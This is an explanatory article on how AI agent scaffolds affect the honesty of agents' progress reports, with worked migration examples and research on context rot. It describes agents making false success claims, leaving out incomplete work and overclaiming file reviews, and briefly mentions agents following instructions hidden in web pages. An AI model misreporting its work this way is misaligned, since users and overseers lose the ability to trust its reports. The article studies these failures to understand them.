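# How the way an AI agent divides its work affects the honesty of its progress reports

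## What is an agent scaffold, and what makes a progress report honest?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or changing records in a database. The model only takes in text and produces text, so a separate program, called a scaffold or harness, has to execute the actions, feed the results back and keep the process going. When the work stops, the agent normally writes a short report to the person who requested the work, saying, for example, that the bug is gone or that the customer's refund went through.

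Often that report is all the person reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe developers who hand off a job and read the report afterward instead of following each step, and agents that resume a job from the records of an earlier session. They checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

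Scaffolds divide work in different ways. The simplest have one model follow a single line of action from start to finish. Some use one model call to write a plan and other calls to carry it out. Others pass parts of the job to additional agents, or explore several alternatives and go back when one fails. These choices clearly could affect how often an agent completes a job. It is less obvious whether they affect how truthfully it reports a job it did not complete. The two effects are easy to confuse because an agent that fails less often has fewer failures to misreport.

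### How an agent runs

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page of documentation for the company's agent software, describes a short run. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The scaffold sends the model the request, standing instructions, and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text requesting an action, in this case running the test suite. The scaffold runs the tests, adds the output (three failures) to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The model next requests the source file and the test file, and the scaffold adds their contents. The model then requests an edit and a second run of the tests, and all three pass. Finally, the model writes only "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The scaffold treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the run, so it delivers this text to the user.

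OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user, which marks the end of the turn. In the basic loop, then, the model ends the run by writing its report, and nothing in the loop tests whether the report is true. Anthropic's software labels such a run "success" and uses error labels for runs that hit a limit on turns or spending. "Success" means only that the loop ended normally, so a run that ended with a false report would get the same label.

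Scaffolds vary widely in size. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, consisting of a loop, one tool, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools and a permission system. *Harness Engineering* sometimes reserves "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product, but it treats the words as near-synonyms, and the difference doesn't affect reporting.

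*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) names four parts that every such program has: the loop, the interface to tools, the management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and controls such as limits and verification. Managing the input matters for reporting because the model writes its report from whatever that input contains. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can use in one call, counting both input and output. Each tool result takes up some of this window, and a long task can fill it. Many scaffolds then use compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. It could also lose a failed test, and the model would then write its final report without any record of the failure in its input,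 even though a full log may still be on disk.

Delegation has a similar effect. A subagent is a separate model run, with its own context, that does part of a task and reports to the agent that started it. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside its own conversation, and only its final message returns to the parent. The parent may then summarize that message for the user. If a subagent skips half its files and writes that it read them all, the parent sees that claim but not the record of tool calls that would show the files were skipped. The scaffold can add some information itself. For example, recent versions of Claude Code mark a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit.

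A verifier determines whether a result is acceptable. It may be a test suite, a program that inspects a database, a second model, or the agent's own judgment. In the auth.ts run, the verifier was the test suite, and the agent chose to run it. A stricter scaffold could run the tests automatically and prevent the agent from finishing until they all pass; *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes the timing of validation and the conditions for stopping in what a harness determines. Researchers who evaluate agents also use verifiers, but only after the run is over, when their findings can no longer change what the agent does or writes.

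### How a run can end

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, the full record of messages and tool calls, from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Classifying a run therefore requires judging the work and the report separately.

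| Ending | State of the work | Content of the report |
|---|---|---|
| True success | Complete | Claims completion |
| Honest failure | Failed or incomplete | Admits it |
| False success | Failed or incomplete | Claims completion |
| Undisclosed gap | Incomplete | Describes the work and leaves out what is missing |
| No report | Either | None; the run stopped first |

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) introduced the terms "false success" and "honest failure." In one example of false success, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way to her card, but the database has no record of it. The agent would have failed honestly if it had told her that it could not make the change, or that it was passing her to a human colleague.

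An undisclosed gap is harder to spot, since every sentence in the report may be true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents collections of files to review and used the tool records to see which files they had opened. Some agents that skipped files said so, some claimed a complete review, and others presented their findings without mentioning the gap, leaving the reader to assume that they had looked at everything. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claim and the silence as misleading, which seems right because someone deciding whether to ship the software would draw the same wrong conclusion from either.

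Statistics on misreporting can easily omit runs that end without a report. Anthropic's software returns no final text when a run hits its turn or budget limit. Advani excluded 3,120 runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, because the agent had stopped midway without recording any status. Excluding these runs is reasonable in a study of false claims, but two designs can then show different misreporting rates merely because one runs out of budget more often and ends without a report.

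An agent can also make the reverse error of finishing the task and never saying so. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this error in simulated household robots by scoring the state of the house and the final report separately. An agent might switch on the lamp as instructed, fail to notice that it had done so, and wander about until its steps ran out. Two models each reached the required state in roughly 40% of episodes, but one ended with a correct report in 37% of all episodes and the other in only 17%. This suggests that an agent can do the work without reporting it correctly, at least in a setting where it gets no confirmation that its actions worked.

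All of this concerns whether the task was completed, which is a fairly coarse question. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can succeed at a task and still describe its work inaccurately, for example by misstating what a test covered. Advani mentions "corrupt success", in which the agent reaches the right end state by breaking the required procedure. The meaning of "incomplete" also varies between studies. Smyth and colleagues credit an agent with a file if a single line unique to that file reached its context, while Advani's benchmarks compare the final state of a database with what the task required. Misreporting rates from the two are therefore not directly comparable.

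### A false report is not necessarily a lie

Someone who lies says what they believe to be false and means to be believed. Establishing either of these for a language model is difficult, and for most purposes here it is unnecessary. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two yes-or-no judgments. E is 1 if the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 otherwise. The report is faithful when E = R and overstates the work when E < R. Neither judgment depends on what the model believed or wanted, and Xu and colleagues decline to treat a mismatch as evidence of intentional deception. An agent that cannot open the required file and uses a web search instead is still faithful if it says so in the report.

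An agent can easily make a false report by mistake. In the general formal model of agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), an agent observes only part of its environment's state at each step. Yang and colleagues describe a case where this matters. After a user reported errors about missing database tables, the agent added code to create the tables and wrote that they would now exist in time. The same errors came back after a restart, and only then did the agent discover that its routine was discarding every SQL statement because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, but its claim about the effect was false, and it may not have known that when it made the claim.

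How much a false report reveals about the agent depends on what the researchers compare it with. Advani and Chen and colleagues use the state of the environment, which the agent may have had no way of seeing. Smyth and colleagues use the agent's own transcript, so a false claim contradicts information the agent had available. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has less of an excuse than one that trusted a faulty confirmation message, but it may still have lost track or simply produced the kind of closing sentence that usually follows a review. Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that the records merely fail to support, such as a claim that the tests pass when the agent never ran them, which may turn out to be true.

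Setting intent aside makes it harder to tell how to fix misreporting. If a model misreports because it lacks information, a better scaffold might supply it, whereas a model that conceals what it knows presumably needs different training or an outside check. But the person reading the report is misled in both cases. In these studies, an honest report is one that matches the work and discloses what is missing.

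### Two ways to count misreporting

Researchers can count misleading reports as a share of failed or incomplete runs, or as a share of all runs. The first figure is the conditional misreporting rate, the second the overall misreporting rate, and a simple product connects them:

overall rate = P(failure) × P(misreport given failure)

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Design A fails in 50% of its runs and misreports 60% of those failures. Design B fails in 20% of its runs and misreports 90% of those failures. In this example, both designs report every real success as a success, and every misreport is a claim of success.

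| Per 100 runs | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 20 |
| Failures the agent admits | 20 | 2 |
| Failures the agent misreports | 30 | 18 |
| Conditional misreporting rate | 60% | 90% |
| Overall misreporting rate | 30% | 18% |
| Share of success claims that are false | 37.5% | about 18% |

The last row follows from the others. Design A claims success in 80 runs, 50 real and 30 false, and 30/80 is 37.5%. Design B claims success in 98 runs, of which 18 are false. Someone who has to act on the reports is better off with B on either of the last two measures. But when B fails, it almost never reports the failure, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the agent to do so. B fails in only 20% of runs, so its overall rate could not exceed 20% even if it never admitted a failure. With A's conditional rate of 60%, B's better reliability would have lowered the overall rate from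 30% to 12%, but its worse reporting raised it to 18%.

Real agents can show the same reversal. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of all runs and Claude Fable 5 in 39%. Among incomplete runs, the rates were 64% for Sonnet 5 and 74% for Fable 5. The order also depends on what counts as a misreport, since Sonnet 5 has the higher rate on both measures when undisclosed gaps are included.

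A higher conditional rate does not by itself show that a design makes the model less honest, either. Suppose design B is design A plus a checking step that repairs 18 of the 20 failures A would have admitted and 12 of the 30 it would have misreported. That leaves 2 admitted failures and 18 misreported ones, which are B's figures, although the agent would describe each remaining failure just as it did before. The rate rises because the check mostly removes failures that are easy to notice, and the agent was already misreporting most of those that remain. To tell this apart from a real change in reporting, researchers would have to compare how two designs report the same failures, or at least failures that are equally easy to notice.

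So a finding that one design misleads its users less than another doesn't show whether the agent fails less often or is more likely to admit it when it fails.

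## How does each design handle a failed step, and where can the failure disappear?

A failed step does not necessarily stop an agent. The scaffold affects what the agent can do next, and how much information about the failure survives until the final report. An invented task makes both easier to follow. An agent has to move 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in five steps:

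1. Export the records from the old database.
2. Convert them to the new format.
3. Load them into the new database.
4. Email each customer a link to the new account page.
5. Shut down the old database.

In step 3 the loading program rejects 40 records because of invalid dates. It prints "960 loaded, 40 rejected" and exits normally, so the scaffold registers no error. Unless the agent repairs the 40 records, an honest report has to mention them. If it doesn't, the person who requested the migration may not learn about them until 40 customers cannot log in and the old database is gone.

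The report may omit the 40 records because the information never reaches the model call that writes it, or because the information reaches that call and the model leaves it out. The scaffold clearly affects the first case, because it determines what each call receives, but its effect on the second is less obvious.

Most of the basic designs date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers tested them on models such as PaLM-540B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current ones. Newer agents still use the same loops with modifications, so how the loops work matters more here than their original test scores.

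### Single-path agents

The standard single-path loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In this loop, a model mixes actions, which query or change the environment and return a result, with "thoughts", which only add text to the context.

```
context = task
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a final answer: deliver it and stop
    if output is an action: result = run(output)
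    if output is a thought: result = nothing
    context = context + output + result
```

The loop has no special branch for failure. The message about the 40 records enters the context like any other result, and the model generates its next output from there. It might write a thought that changes the plan, correct the dates and load the 40 records again, or go on to the emails. It can't return to the state before step 3, but it can repair the damage in later steps.

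Sometimes the agent does neither and gets stuck. Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct's runs on a question-answering benchmark and classed 47% of the failures as reasoning errors, including a frequent pattern in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of the failures followed a search that had returned nothing useful. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for software architects, also warns that a ReAct agent can repeat a failed tool call over and over. In the migration, the agent might run the loader on the same 40 records until it reached its step limit, leaving no report. This evidence concerns reliability and doesn't show what the agent would have written about the 40 records.

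Even in a single context, the message can go missing before the model writes its report. Scaffolds often shorten long tool results. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cut each result to at most 500 lines in its coding experiments. A loader that printed one line per record would produce 1,000 lines, and some or all of the rejections could fall in the half that the model never received. Compaction can remove the message later. If the message survives both, it is far back in a long context by step 5, where the model may make less use of it (an effect known as context rot). The model can also write "Migration complete" even when the message is still in its context. No other model call reads the record of the run, so nothing later would catch the omission.

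This kind of agent follows a greedy single path, taking the option that looks best at each step and never going back. It is sometimes called "depth-first" because it pushes ahead along one line, but that name is misleading, since classical depth-first search does backtrack. In the depth-first version of the search method in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the program follows the most promising line until it produces an output or rates the current state as hopeless, then returns to the parent state and tries the next option. *Tree of Thoughts* also tested something close to a greedy single path by switching off backtracking in a crossword solver. The solver kept filling in the most promising word and could overwrite earlier letters, much as a coding agent can edit a file twice without ever restoring the old version. The paper compares this to a "greedy" breadth-first search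 that keeps only one state at each step.

### Planner-executor agents

A planner-executor agent decides on its steps before taking any. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats *ReWOO* (2023) as a starting point for this line of work. In *ReWOO*, a planner writes the whole plan, with a placeholder for each step's result. "Workers" call the tools and fill in the placeholders, and a "solver" then reads the plan and all the results and writes the answer.

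```
plan = planner(task)
for each step in plan:
    results[step] = worker(step, earlier results it refers to)
report = solver(task, plan, results)
```

Without replanning, the run continues as planned despite the 40 rejections. The loader's message fills the placeholder for step 3, the emails go out, and the old database shuts down. No model reads the message until after the shutdown. The design is therefore poorly suited to repairing the failure but fairly well suited to reporting it, because the solver gets the loader's exact message next to the plan that called for 1,000 records. For tasks that ask for actions rather than answers, *ReWOO* has the solver return the status of the work. It also found that telling the solver to use the plans and results "with caution" improved performance, partly because the solver could make up for some earlier failures.

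The accuracy of the solver's report depends largely on what the executor puts in the placeholder. Del Rosario and colleagues describe executors ranging from a few lines of ordinary code to a full ReAct agent assigned to one step. Ordinary code might pass on only the loader's exit status, which was normal. A ReAct agent might see the 40 rejections and still return "Step 3 complete, records loaded." In either case the solver never receives the number 40, so its report would be false even if it accurately summarized everything it was given.

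The guide recommends a fixed plan mainly for security. A ReAct agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page it reads, whereas tool output cannot add steps to a plan the model has already written. For the same reason, the message about the 40 records can't add a repair step. The guide's optional verifier doesn't help, because it inspects the plan before execution begins, and the migration plan was fine.

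A fixed plan can also make an agent less reliable. In *ADaPT*, Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) compared a plan-once agent with a ReAct agent that used the same executor. The plan-once agent did as well in a simulated household (43.3% each), worse on a shopping site (17% against 32%) and better in a crafting game (27% against 19%). They attribute its weakness to the whole task failing when one step is too hard for the executor.

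Replanning adds a check after each step or action:

```
plan = planner(task)
while steps remain:
    result = executor(next step)
    history = history + result
    if a check finds a problem with the plan:
        plan = planner(task, plan, reason, history)
report = model(task, plan, results)
```

The agent now has a chance to repair the dates before the emails go out, but it could also lose the 40 records in two new places, the check and the new plan. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) uses a "supervisor" model to assess the execution and give a reason, and prompts the planner to replan if the reason points to a fundamental problem, such as a wrong approach or a missing prerequisite. A 4% rejection rate may not count as one, since the approach worked for 960 records. If the planner does replan, it might reasonably write "Continue with the 960 valid records", and every step after that would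 succeed completely. The report would then have to compare the results with the original task to expose the gap, because the latest plan no longer includes the 40 records.

### Recursive delegation

ADaPT, a method proposed by Prasad and colleagues, first gives the whole task to an executor, a ReAct agent. A planner splits the task only if the executor reports failure, and the procedure then starts again on each part.

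```
function adapt(task, depth):
    if depth > maximum: return False
    if executor(task) reports "task completed": return True
    subtasks, logic = planner(task)
    outcomes = [adapt(s, depth + 1) for each s in subtasks]
    return logic(outcomes)
```

ADaPT's planner links subtasks with AND when all must succeed, and with OR when one success is enough, as in looking for a mug on the countertop or in the cabinet. ADaPT doesn't write a report for the user. It passes only a true or false value back up, and a product built on this loop would need another model call to turn that value into prose.

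ADaPT therefore depends heavily on whether the executor judges its own work correctly. An executor that has loaded 960 records and reports "task completed" ends the whole procedure before any planner gets involved. Prasad and colleagues compared the success rate reported by the executor with the rate measured by the environment. The executor overestimated its success slightly in the household tasks and the crafting game. On the shopping site, where a product can partly match a request, it overestimated by more than 30 percentage points, and the algorithm stopped when it should have split the task further. A load that is 96% complete is more like a partial match on the shopping site than a task in the crafting game. The experiment used GPT-3.5 models, so the size of the error is weak evidence about current agents, but the experiment does show how an executor's false claim of success can become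 the result that the whole system reports.

ADaPT also limits what information passes from one executor to another. In the household tasks, the controller passes on information only from successful subtasks, so a new executor receives no text about earlier failures. On the shopping site, the planner is told which subtasks failed but not why. If the migration followed the shopping site's rule, the planner would be told that "load the records" had failed but not about the 40 dates.

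In *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each agent in the tree can decide for itself to split its goal. Besides the usual thoughts and actions, it can expand into several subgoals under a control rule.

```
function agent(goal):
    repeat:
        output = model(goal, context)
        if output is "done": return Success
        if output is "failure", or the limit is reached: return Failure
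        if output is an expansion: return combine(rule, subgoals)
        otherwise: carry out the thought or action, add it to the context

function combine(rule, subgoals):
    sequence: run agents in order, fail at the first failure
    fallback: run agents in order, succeed at the first success
    parallel: run all agents, return the majority result
```

The choice of rule can decide whether the 40 bad records make the loading step fail. Suppose the agent splits the step into five batches of 200 records, and all 40 bad dates fall in the last batch. Under the sequence rule, the last agent returns failure and so does the step. Under the parallel rule, four agents return success and one returns failure, so the step counts as a success by majority vote. The last agent truthfully reported that it failed, but the vote discarded its answer, so the failure disappeared without any agent making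 a false statement. Choi and colleagues recommend the parallel rule for independent subgoals, such as putting several objects in different places, and a programmer might think of independent batches the same way. The step can also succeed under the fallback rule, where "load all records, otherwise load the valid ones" returns success after loading 960 records.

After an expansion, the parent agent returns the combined result directly, without another turn to compare it with its original goal. A single value also loses detail even when it's correct. Under the sequence rule, the result would correctly be a failure, but the report writer couldn't know that 960 records arrived safely and only 40 did not.

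### Tree search

A tree-search agent saves intermediate states, scores or describes them, and can resume from any of them.

```
tree = {starting state}
until a solution is accepted or the budget runs out:
    state = choose a saved state
    try one or more continuations from it
    score or summarize each new state and save it in the tree
return the accepted solution, or whatever the stopping rule selects
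```

The versions differ mostly in how they choose the next state. Tree of Thoughts uses a fixed order, breadth-first or depth-first, and searches over pieces of reasoning rather than actions in an environment. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended the idea to agents that act. Their method, LATS, repeats six operations: it selects a state, expands it by sampling several actions, evaluates the results, simulates onward until the attempt ends, passes the outcome back up the tree, and, if the attempt failed, has the model write a reflection on it. It selects states by the formula

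UCT(s) = V(s) + w √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

where V(s) is the estimated value of state s, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets how much the search favors less-visited states. Suppose the agent has gone past step 2 ten times, eight times by loading the records as they are (value 0.8) and twice by correcting the dates first (value 0.5). With w = 1, the first option scores 0.8 + 0.54 = 1.34 and the second 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57. LATS would try correcting the dates again, even though that option has the lower value so far. A greedy single-path agent would never get this second look.

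LATS also passes information about a failure directly from one attempt to another, by adding the reflection to the context of later attempts. But it produces a reflection only if something classifies the attempt as failed. An attempt that ends with 960 records in place and a high score would not produce one.

In TreeFlex, by contrast, a language model makes the choice, alternating between two roles. As "Reflection", it reads a short summary (a "card") of each saved state, picks a state, and writes an instruction for what to do there. As "Execution", it carries out the instruction and either saves a new state with its own card or proposes a final solution. Reflection then approves the proposal or sends the work back to a saved state.

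Suppose Execution loads the records and writes on its card that the load had "some date errors". Reflection returns to the state after step 2 and instructs Execution to make the load run cleanly. Execution's context now contains nothing from the abandoned branch. It writes a conversion script that skips any row with an invalid date. The loader prints "960 loaded, 0 rejected", and Execution proposes the migration as complete, with no errors. The only remaining sign of trouble is the phrase "some date errors" on the abandoned branch's card. Only Reflection could ask what happened to those rows, and it would have to notice a problem that isn't in the proposal.

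A search loses failures differently from a single context, because it abandons the branch where the failure is visible and may keep one where the failure no longer shows. Scoring can make this worse if the scorer ranks a load without errors above a complete one.

Some of the system's features help counter this. For coding tasks, the harness attaches its own receipt to each result, listing the changed files and the tests that ran, so Reflection does not have to rely entirely on the model's card. In training, Li and colleagues also avoided relying on written reports when they penalized work outside the assigned instruction. They judged each search or retrieval separately, because a report can omit work or attribute it to the wrong step.

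Search methods also need a rule for what to return when the budget runs out. TreeFlex's search procedure returns no approved answer and gives the reason it stopped, so the harness reports the failure honestly without the model's help. The crossword solver in Tree of Thoughts outputs the deepest state it reached, whether or not that state solves the puzzle. This is harmless for a crossword because anyone can see the blank squares, but a half-finished migration has no such visible gaps.

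### Restoring a context does not undo an action

Tree search assumes that the agent can return to an earlier step, which is easy for text. Zhou and colleagues point out that a language model can do this for any step if the program copies the earlier text back into its input. They restrict LATS to tasks where going back is feasible. Their benchmarks included programming problems and a simulated shop, which are easy to reset.

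Choi and colleagues argue that an agent can rarely restore an earlier state in the real world. It can't undo slicing an apple, for example. An agent also often sees only part of its surroundings, so it may not know what it would have to restore. ReAcTree therefore uses its tree to divide goals among agents and never tries to return the house to an earlier state. In its coding tasks, TreeFlex restores the repository's files as well as the text, but it starts a new shell, so running processes and shell variables do not carry over.

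In the migration, suppose the scaffold restores only the context from just before step 3. The restored text describes the new database as empty, but it holds 960 records. If the agent runs the loader again, it may create 960 duplicates, or the loader may reject all 960 as duplicates and hide the original 40 errors among 1,000 error messages. The situation would be worse if the agent had already reached step 4, because no restoration can recall an email. With no record of the first round of emails, the agent would send a second and then report in good faith that it had emailed each customer once.

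Backtracking can remove one source of false reports and add another. An agent that returns to an earlier context loses its memory of what it did after that point, so its report may omit actions with outside effects unless the scaffold logs them separately and shows the log to whoever writes the report. A single-path agent with an intact context does not have this problem.

### Four choices that usually come bundled

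Each of these designs has a single name but combines at least four choices: how it divides the task, whether the agent can resume an earlier state, whether the agent's parts work in separate contexts, and what produces the final output.

| Design | Who divides the task | Resumes earlier states | Separate contexts | What produces the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model, as it goes | No | No | The same model in the same context |
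| ReWOO | A planner, once | No | Yes | A solver that reads the plan and all results |
| ADaPT | A planner, after a reported failure | No | Yes | A program that combines true and false values |
| ReAcTree | Any agent in the tree | No | Yes, with a shared memory for object locations | A program that applies the control rules |
| Tree of Thoughts | The researcher who sets the size of a step | Yes, text only | One per branch | A program that picks a state |
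| LATS | The model, one action at a time | Yes, where the task allows it | One per branch, plus shared reflections | The attempt that succeeds, if one does |
| TreeFlex | Reflection, one instruction at a time | Yes, including files in coding tasks | Yes | Execution proposes, Reflection approves |

These choices could be combined differently. For example, a single-path agent could give its full record to a separate model to write the report, a planner could share one context with its executor, and a tree-search agent could let every branch read about the other branches' failures. When two designs from the table differ in how often they misreport, the cause might therefore be any of the four choices or the prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own comparisons, which are between complete systems.

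An agent may also rarely use an option that its design gives it. Before Li and colleagues trained TreeFlex on coding tasks, 43% of its test runs returned to an earlier state at least once. After training, only 12% did, although the trained version solved more tasks. Most of its runs therefore looked like a single path divided into segments. FoldAgent, a delegating agent they used for comparison, is built mainly around starting separate branches, but with its original instructions and an untrained model, it did so in only 2 of 1,500 coding runs. A study that labeled those runs "delegation" would mostly have measured a single-path agent.

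Current coding agents combine these designs. Claude Code and Codex both run the basic loop from the previous section. Both can write a plan before editing, and the plan then usually sits in the same context as the work. Claude Code can also start subagents. Both agents can run shell commands, so in a project that uses Git, the model can restore files after a failed attempt. This is a form of backtracking, but it is the reverse of copying old text into the input, because the files return to an earlier state while the context keeps the whole history, including the failed attempt. This may be better for honest reporting, since the model can still read what went wrong.

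For the migration, such an agent might delegate step 3 to a subagent, get back "Records loaded", and carry out the other four steps itself. It would then report on step 3 from the subagent's summary and on the rest from the raw results. Whether the agent counts as single-path or delegating matters less than whether it delegated the step that failed.

### The case for and against blaming the single path

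One hypothesis is that single-path agents hide more failures than the other designs. Part of the argument is that they have fewer ways to respond to a failure. If a single-path agent can't repair the 40 records by going forward, it can only carry on or admit the problem, and admitting it only informs the user. A tree-search agent can also go back and use the failure to guide its search. LATS, for example, lowers the value of a failed attempt and writes a reflection for the next one.

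A lack of alternatives explains why a single-path agent might end with incomplete work, but not why it would describe that work as complete. The agent can always report the failure in one sentence, such as "40 records failed".

Invested effort might fill that gap. People often find it hard to write off a project after putting a lot of work into it, and a long context full of progress might affect a model similarly. The mechanism would probably be different, because a model generates text that fits what came before, and "Migration complete" fits a long log of completed steps. The papers that introduced these loops did not test this. The prediction also depends on what counts as effort. If it is total work, the tree-search agent should be more prone to false claims, because on research questions the trained version of TreeFlex generated about 5,700 tokens per run and the single-path agent about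 800. If it is the amount of progress visible in the context that produces the report, tree search could still be less prone to false claims, because it spreads the work over many contexts.

A single-path agent assesses its work from the same context in which it did the work. If it misread the loader's message in step 3, its later text builds on the misreading, and its final report repeats it. A fresh reader might not make the same mistake, so Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an automated verifier use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner it checks. But agents in other designs assess their own work too. The executors in ADaPT and the agents in ReAcTree declare their own success, and the overestimate of more than 30 points came from executors inside a delegating system. The weakness of self-assessment is a reason for independent checking, which any of the designs could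 include or leave out.

The opposing hypothesis is that dividing the work hides more failures. A planner that reads only its executors' summaries can't report what they omit, and each handover is another chance for an omission. If a note about the 40 records had an independent 90% chance of surviving each handover, it would have about a 73% chance of surviving three. These figures are invented, but more handovers would still tend to lose more information unless someone along the way checked the raw results. A single-path agent with an intact context still has the words "40 rejected" in its input when it writes the report.

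The ReAct experiments offer some indirect support for the value of raw results. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with a method in which the model reasoned without looking anything up. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures they examined with that method and for none with ReAct. This suggests that a model makes up less when it has the evidence in its context, but the comparison doesn't test delegation, because both methods answered trivia questions within a single context.

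This hypothesis is also too strong if it means that planners see only summaries. The planner in *Beyond Entangled Planning* receives the history of actions and observations along with the supervisor's reason. ReWOO's solver reads the results that the workers return, which may be raw tool output. TreeFlex adds a receipt that the model didn't write. By contrast, FoldAgent replaces a finished branch with the branch's own report, and a single-path agent may have lost the raw results to compaction. The information available to the report's writer varies about as much within each design as between designs.

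An experiment could distinguish the two hypotheses. Researchers could plant the same 40 rejections in every design, use the same model throughout, and record for each run whether the number 40 was in the context of the call that wrote the report. If dividing the work is the problem, most omissions should occur in runs where the number was missing from that context, and a planner with the full history should report about as well as a single-path agent. If the single path is the problem, single-path agents should omit the 40 records more often even when the number is in the context.

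## Does a long context make an agent's report less accurate?

By the time an agent writes its report, an early failure such as the 40 rejected records may be far back in a long context, or a summary may have replaced it. Long contexts are a problem because of context rot, the decline in a model's accuracy as its input grows longer, even when the task is no harder. Scaffolds counter context rot by shortening the context, which is how a summary can come to replace the original record of a failure. Most research on context rot and on shortening contexts measures whether a model gets the right answer, and only a little of it examines what an agent tells its user.

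### Chroma's experiments

The term comes from *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests with longer inputs often require more reasoning too, so a lower score may have little to do with length. In most of its experiments, Chroma therefore used the same question and the same text containing the answer, and varied only the amount of other text.

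Several of the experiments hid one sentence (the "needle") in a long collection of essays or research papers (the "haystack") and asked a question that only this sentence answered. One question asked for the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. Chroma tried each combination at eight input lengths and eleven positions, making 194,480 model calls in total.

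Chroma first varied how similar in meaning the needle was to the question. For the essay questions, similarity scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. With short inputs, the better models found even the less similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the more similar ones. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Chroma then added distractors, sentences that nearly answered the question, such as one about advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer contexts. An agent's log is full of such near-answers. In the migration, "1,000 records exported" from step 1 could mislead a model checking how many records arrived.

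All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack's essays than when it left them in their logical order. Chroma could not explain this result. It also tested whether a needle is harder to find among texts on its own topic, and the results were mixed.

A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered the questions once from the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both versions, but they still did better with the short one.

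In the last experiment, models had to copy a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words that were identical except for one, such as a single "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". Every model became less accurate as the sequence grew, and some added words that were not in the input. This experiment is weaker evidence about input length, because the models also had to write more when the sequence was longer.

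Chroma also noticed that, with distractors present, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a wrong answer confidently. An accuracy score counts both as failures, but only the confident wrong answer would mislead a user into thinking the question was settled. The Claude models' responses that an answer was missing were also sometimes wrong. When asked how many days passed between two events, Sonnet 4 responded that the conversation did not contain the dates, although it did.

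### Length alone, and a model's own mistakes

A model might fail on a long input because it can't find the relevant text, or because it finds the text and uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated these two causes. They put filler between the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and tested separately whether the model could recite both word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

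The effect persisted when Du and colleagues replaced the filler with blank space. They then masked the filler, so that the model processed only the facts and the question, and only the distance between them changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, the Llama model's accuracy at adding three numbers fell from 97% to 47%.

The paper reports drops of 13.9% to 85%, but the larger commercial models of the time often lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and 7 percentage points on math problems. Gemini 2.0 did 6 points better on the math problems with the space than without it. These models are old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents. The distinction still applies, though, since an agent could quote the loader's message correctly and nevertheless conclude that the migration was complete.

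A long run also leaves the model's own mistakes in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. If a model got each step right with a fixed probability *p*, it would get *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% accuracy per step, it would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. The models did worse than a fixed error rate would predict because their accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

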